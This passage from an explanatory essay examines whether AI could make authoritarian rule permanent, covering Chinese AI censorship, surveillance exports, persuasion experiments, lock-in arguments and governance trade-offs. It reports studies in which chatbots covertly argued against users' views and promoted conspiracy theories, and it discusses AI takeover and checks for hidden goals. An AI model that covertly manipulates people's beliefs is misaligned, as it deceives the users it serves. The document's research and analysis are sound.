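Censorship failed to stop people from using the internet and social media to voice their anger and organise protests. By most accounts, the army was also unwilling to crush the protests for the ruler. Better surveillance might have identified organisers earlier, but he would still have needed people willing to arrest them.

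Tunisia is weak evidence about current AI, since its government had nothing like today's facial recognition or language models. But it does show why heavy digital repression can be a misleading sign of strength. Governments may censor heavily because they fear their people. If so, a simple comparison across countries would make the tools look less effective than they are.

### Language models in censorship and policing

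The data in these studies end by 2021, before large language models came into wide use. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes what China has added since. The report, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, draws on government purchases, company filings, job postings and tests of Chinese models.

AI now does much of China's online censorship, and can find and delete banned material within seconds. The law requires companies to censor their own platforms, which creates a market for tools that make this cheaper. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the country's largest technology companies, sell such tools to smaller firms. Competing businesses therefore supply part of the state's censorship.

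A 2025 national standard also requires developers to exclude any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censor pictures as well as text.

The government is also introducing AI into policing, courts and prisons. It is encouraging courts to use AI to draft routine documents and to recommend judgments and sentences. Judges can refuse to serve a ruler, for example by acquitting someone he wants in prison. They could still do so if an AI system recommended a conviction, but they might have to explain why they ignored the recommendation.

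Some minorities once had a little protection from surveillance because few censors could read their languages. The Chinese state is now developing systems to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some of them. Commercial models do this poorly because there is little profit in serving such small groups, so the state is paying for better ones.

After reviewing more than 100 job postings for censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that companies still need human reviewers for the cultural and political judgment that AI lacks. They expect better AI to reduce this need. If they are right, fewer people will be able to let a forbidden post through, which would support the argument that AI removes human checks.

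These findings show what the state and its suppliers are building, but Ryan and colleagues do not measure whether the new systems reduce protest, deter defections or prolong the party's rule. The police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied involved an older kind of AI, so a language model in a courtroom or a censor's office may not have a similar effect.

### Exports and the number of dictatorships

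Other governments can buy many of these tools. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. According to Frantz and colleagues, the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes by 2019, and private Israeli companies had reportedly sold spying software to governments including those of Angola, Bahrain and Nicaragua.

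Surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and few dictatorships could recruit and train a force of that size. A government can now import the equipment and teach a small group to run it, which could spread robust authoritarianism to countries with no AI industry of their own. But the buyer may come to depend on a foreign supplier for repairs and updates. Sales figures alone also do not show that the equipment keeps anyone in power.

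The number of dictatorships has not fallen as these tools have spread. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The analysis site Re: Russia divides the autocracies into 35 closed ones and 57 electoral ones, which hold elections without real democracy. About 6 billion people live in the 92 autocracies.

This count can't show whether AI makes dictatorships last. It rises when a democracy decays, even if existing dictatorships are no more secure. It also combines very different governments, few of which try to control all of life. According to Re: Russia, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg thinks the current turn towards autocracy is much slower than those of the twentieth century, and usually involves less violence and less complete control.

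### Persuasion by AI

A regime that could make people believe in it would have less need to watch them. Experiments suggest AI is already better at changing minds than almost any person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a person or an AI.

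Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by about 8 points, and AI beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and could win up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and at raising real money for charity.

AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a claim was false, which would suit a propagandist.

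When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A more realistic experiment found much less persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

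The two studies are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when people discuss a subject with it for 15 minutes, but most people rarely do this with a chatbot they use for other things. This may also explain why Karthik Tadepalli, a writer on the forum LessWrong, found no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside experiments (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. But a totalitarian state could require such conversations at school, at work or as a condition of party membership, and repeat them before the effect wore off. The 1-point result is therefore more reassuring about a free country than about a state that controls all media.

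Participants in these experiments could also hear other views as soon as they had finished. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. AI could raise belief in a theory as well as reduce it, but a later correction reversed the increase. A government that controlled every source of information could prevent the correction and stop its citizens from using AI that argued for the other side.

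Such a government might still be unable to make people believe whatever it wanted. The participants had volunteered and had no reason to fear the person or machine they were talking to. People who know that a chatbot works for the police may distrust its arguments and pretend to agree with them. The state might then mistake obedience for belief, as it could in any other survey of frightened people.

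Changing someone's view of a policy is also easier than making them loyal to a ruler whose failures affect them every day. None of these experiments measured whether people became less willing to protest or officials less likely to defect. Officials may be the hardest to convince, because they know more about how the country is run. The Soviet and Chinese leaders in Caplan's account lost faith despite decades of official propaganda.

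## From a lasting regime to a permanent one

A regime that is very hard to remove can still be far from permanent. Suppose that war, revolt and succession each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The combined risk is about 3%, so the regime lasts about 33 years on average. If AI removed the risks from revolt and succession, the average would rise to about 100 years, but the regime would have only about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut its total yearly risk to about 1 in 1,400, or to about 1 in 1.4 million to last a million years. A ruler who wants permanence must therefore remove nearly every cause of change, including some so rare that no past government had to deal with them.

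The yearly risk can fall over time, however. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that rulers could reach "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is very likely to survive for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. If the periods keep doubling and it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which total 1,270 years. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government will still fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%. A ruler can therefore start without the means to rule for ever, as long as he keeps finding ways to make the regime safer.

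### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that permanence is technically possible. It argues that, with AGI, people could store complex values for a very long time without losing any information, and could build institutions whose AI systems keep pursuing those values. It also argues that such an institution could survive for millions, perhaps even trillions, of years if most of the leading powers backed it and armed it well enough to defend itself.

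The second claim requires solving the alignment problem, though an easier version than the one AI companies face. AI at about the human level would be enough. A dominant power could also ban rival systems, so it could use AI that is slow and expensive and check it very thoroughly.

Past rulers could leave their wishes only in writing, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never considered. A stored AGI could answer such questions, as could a digital copy of a human brain if that becomes possible. Keeping several copies of either would protect against damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point before the next repair, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep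 others elsewhere.

An AI system's values can drift even if the original system is stored perfectly, because the system has to learn about the world to act in it. Human values are tied to habits and intuitions that change with experience, and the same may be true of AGI. Suppose an AI system has governed a province for 20 years and proposes a policy its makers never considered. The institution could start up several copies of the original system, which have not drifted, and describe the situation to each in a different way. If the copies reject the governing system's reasoning, the institution can reset that system. It could reset systems with routine jobs to a tested state much more often, and a majority vote among systems with different experiences would cancel out random changes in their values.

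The copies might sometimes disagree, or an argument might corrupt every system that considers it. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could then choose a safe but inferior policy and ban the argument. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new situations ever arose.

The third claim is that nobody could overthrow an institution that already dominated the world. Its AI systems would do every essential job, so people could not harm it by refusing to work. They would have to attack it, and it could prevent this by controlling powerful weapons and space travel. Even watching everyone might be affordable. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. They report that the price of computing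 has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the cost would be about $400 a year after three decades.

Natural disasters would become a serious threat over such long periods. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an irreversible collapse this century. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster in a million years is about 63%. But asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, and machines with nuclear power could survive that.

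Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, but still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens, who could be stronger. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a trillion-year society is feasible.

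These judgements are about what people could build. Finnveden and his co-authors say they are not arguing that anyone will build it, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution that they could not later change. The argument is also not specific to tyranny, since the same methods could protect elections or a ban on certain weapons.

### What counts as lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord describes existential catastrophe in *The precipice* (2020) as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia are both examples. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Ord defines lock-in as a point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

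Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by probability instead. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. If a dictator could free his people any day but never will, Ord's definition may not apply, because change is possible, but theirs does, because change is very unlikely. Using their definition also avoids the question of whether an AI system built to reject a change is "able" to make it.

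The definition treats very different societies alike. It would cover both a ruler who imposes his first idea on everyone for ever and a free society that keeps its values because it has thought about them for centuries and still agrees with them. MacAskill adds that nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a large part of civilisation's existence, and that predictably change how good the future is. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, uses a looser definition that covers anything that stays stable for centuries or longer. A tyranny of 300 years would qualify, though it could end without changing the long-term future much.

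### From totalitarianism to concentrated power

Lock-in matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If future generations could undo anything done now, it would be hard to help people a million years from now, except by preventing extinction. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is still fairly easy to shape, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

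In his 2025 essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely possible outcomes differ in how good they are) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Good outcomes can become fixed too, so this is not an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

One cause he considers is the end of death. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Another cause is the design of new minds. Most future beings may be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule subjects who sincerely supported him, and would not need to watch or control them.

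MacAskill concludes that a permanent world dictatorship need not be totalitarian, much as Caplan thought that a regime would need little terror to control an obedient population. This complicates the idea of stable totalitarianism, because a regime secure enough to last forever could give up police terror and propaganda.

80,000 Hours has widened its focus in a similar way. It ranked stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", below its top priorities, in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Its later profile, *Extreme power concentration*, has the highest priority rating and covers any situation in which a small number of people make all the important decisions, whether they gain this power through a coup, enormous wealth or preventing others from understanding what is happening. 80,000 Hours says such power could lead to tyranny, but that even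 a benevolent ruler would be harmful, because most people would lose their political power and fewer values would shape the future.

The newer profile covers more ways of gaining power and more kinds of rule, and it doesn't require a regime to last for thousands of years, so its higher rating does not mean that stable totalitarianism has become more likely.

### Objections to permanence

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software does not age as people do, but programmers alter it and it stops working properly over time. Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world, because he thinks MacAskill's case depends on a single AI system improving very suddenly.

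*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers the first objection. Unlike a company, an AI institution could bring back its founders exactly as they were and ask them to inspect its current managers. This method does not depend on the assumption, which Hanson rejects, that an AI system's values are separate from the rest of its mind.

Hanson's example of software still raises a real difficulty, because old programs often fail when the world around them changes. An original copy of an AI ruler would also have to learn about a changed world before it could judge anything. The safest response is to prevent change, but a dictatorship with serious rivals would fall behind if it stagnated, so it must let its AI systems keep learning. The argument that drift can be prevented is therefore strongest for a regime that already dominates the world.

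In a later essay, MacAskill responds to the doubt about a takeover. He expects AI that improves AI to make capabilities grow faster and faster, so a small lead could become decisive without a sudden jump. He also says a balance of power could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack, because each government could then keep its territory indefinitely. AI officials with fixed goals would also not lose faith when they saw that people abroad were richer, as Caplan thinks Soviet officials did. But new weapons ended earlier periods when defence had the advantage, such as the age of castles. For a balance of power to last, defence would have to keep its advantage until there was nothing important left to invent.

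Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, generational change and disorder within a society, but is less likely to end military competition between societies. He replies that competition might itself have a predictable result, with the most productive and aggressive beings taking over. He argues that this century would still be exceptionally important if it decided whether the future belongs to entrenched rulers, to such competitors or to a free and changing society. That defends his claim about the century, but it makes permanent tyranny only one of several possibilities.

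Both Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* also argue that the chance of lock-in accumulates over time, because a society can avoid it for centuries and then enter a state it never leaves. For example, if the chance is 0.1% a year, it is about 63% over 1,000 years. This is a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually, but it applies to a stable democracy as much as to a stable dictatorship.

Hanson's last objection is that "forever" is an exaggeration, because any power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors accept this limit, though it would make almost no difference to people living under such a regime.

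### Estimates of the risk

Stephen Clare's 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours gives a rough estimate for about the next century. It multiplies three probabilities:

- a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to entrench himself
- a 25% chance that someone tries
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

The result is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320, which the profile rounds to 0.3%. Clare is very uncertain about all three numbers, and because they are multiplied together, doubling each one raises the result to 2.5%. The 5% is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be a mistake to treat the estimate as a reason not to resist.

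Caplan's estimate of 5% is 16 times higher, but the two describe different events.

| | Clare | Caplan |
|---|---|---|
| When the regime must arise | Within about 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | At least 1,000 years |
| Where it must rule | Not specified, but it needs a decisive advantage over its rivals | The whole world |
| What makes it possible | Future technology, particularly AI | Anything |

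Caplan's figure looks close to Clare's when spread evenly over ten centuries, but this is mostly a coincidence, because Caplan gave AI almost no role. The two figures therefore do not confirm each other.

Clare's first factor is the easiest to question. Finnveden and his co-authors think the necessary technology will probably be feasible once AGI exists, so anyone who expects AGI this century should probably put that factor above 25%. The other two factors depend on what rulers will want and how well others will resist them, which research on error correction or AI design cannot settle.

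### The dilemma of central enforcement

Some proposals for making AI safe would create institutions that a tyrant would want to control. Dafoe identifies security and autonomy as two crucial principles for governing AI, and says they are in tension. He describes four kinds of international body. The weakest would set safety standards. The next would also check whether countries followed them and authorise sanctions against those that did not. A third would have enough power to enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would have a monopoly on developing strategically important AI.

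Stronger bodies could stop more dangerous projects, but anyone who captured them would also gain more. A tyrant who took over a standards agency would control little more than its rules, while one who took over the monopoly might gain a lead over every rival, which past dictators lacked. Dafoe asks, without claiming to know the answer, which arrangements would keep AI safe while infringing least on people's freedom, and how to build a government that cannot slide into totalitarianism.

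Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each major risk they involve. In the one they favour, countries build an "Off Switch" (the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere) and eventually use it to halt development of the most advanced AI. In the other three, the US government races to build superhuman AI, governments mostly leave companies alone, or countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

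| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They do not rate the risk of harmful lock-in as low in any of the four futures, and it is the only risk that their preferred plan does not reduce to low. They admit that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and enforcement by several countries could make this less likely. They also rate the risk of lock-in no higher under a halt than under light regulation, so avoiding central enforcement would not clearly reduce the risk of tyranny.

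The amount of surveillance a halt would require depends on what has to be watched. Training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor data centres without reading anyone's messages. If a small group could build dangerous AI with ordinary computers, governments might have to watch far more people. A halt that also limited research into methods that need less computing power might keep the surveillance narrower, but it would mean controlling what scientists study.

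80,000 Hours notes that concentrated power could reduce some other dangers. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and a single dominant country would have no rival great power to fight. But the struggle to become dominant could lead rivals to take greater risks. Some safeguards avoid this trade-off, such as checking AI systems for hidden goals, which helps prevent both a takeover by AI and a coup by the people who control it.

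Avoiding lock-in may also require institutions that last. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill argues that if values are going to become fixed, open-minded ones are better, but that removing the risk altogether is better still. But a free world that does nothing to protect itself might eventually lose to a group that wants to rule for ever. People therefore need to make some institutions and ideas permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. He suggests protecting free speech and political experiments, and even limiting how populous any one country can become.

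Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to enforce such limits could itself make values permanent. He thinks it would do so much faster than competition would, and that MacAskill overlooks this danger in his own proposals.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. An AI system could guard a constitution by stopping coups while obeying election results. Its makers would still have to decide who can vote, what counts as a fair election and whether a majority may abolish the system. If they made a mistake and left no way to amend those rules, later generations would find it as hard to correct as a dictator's orders.
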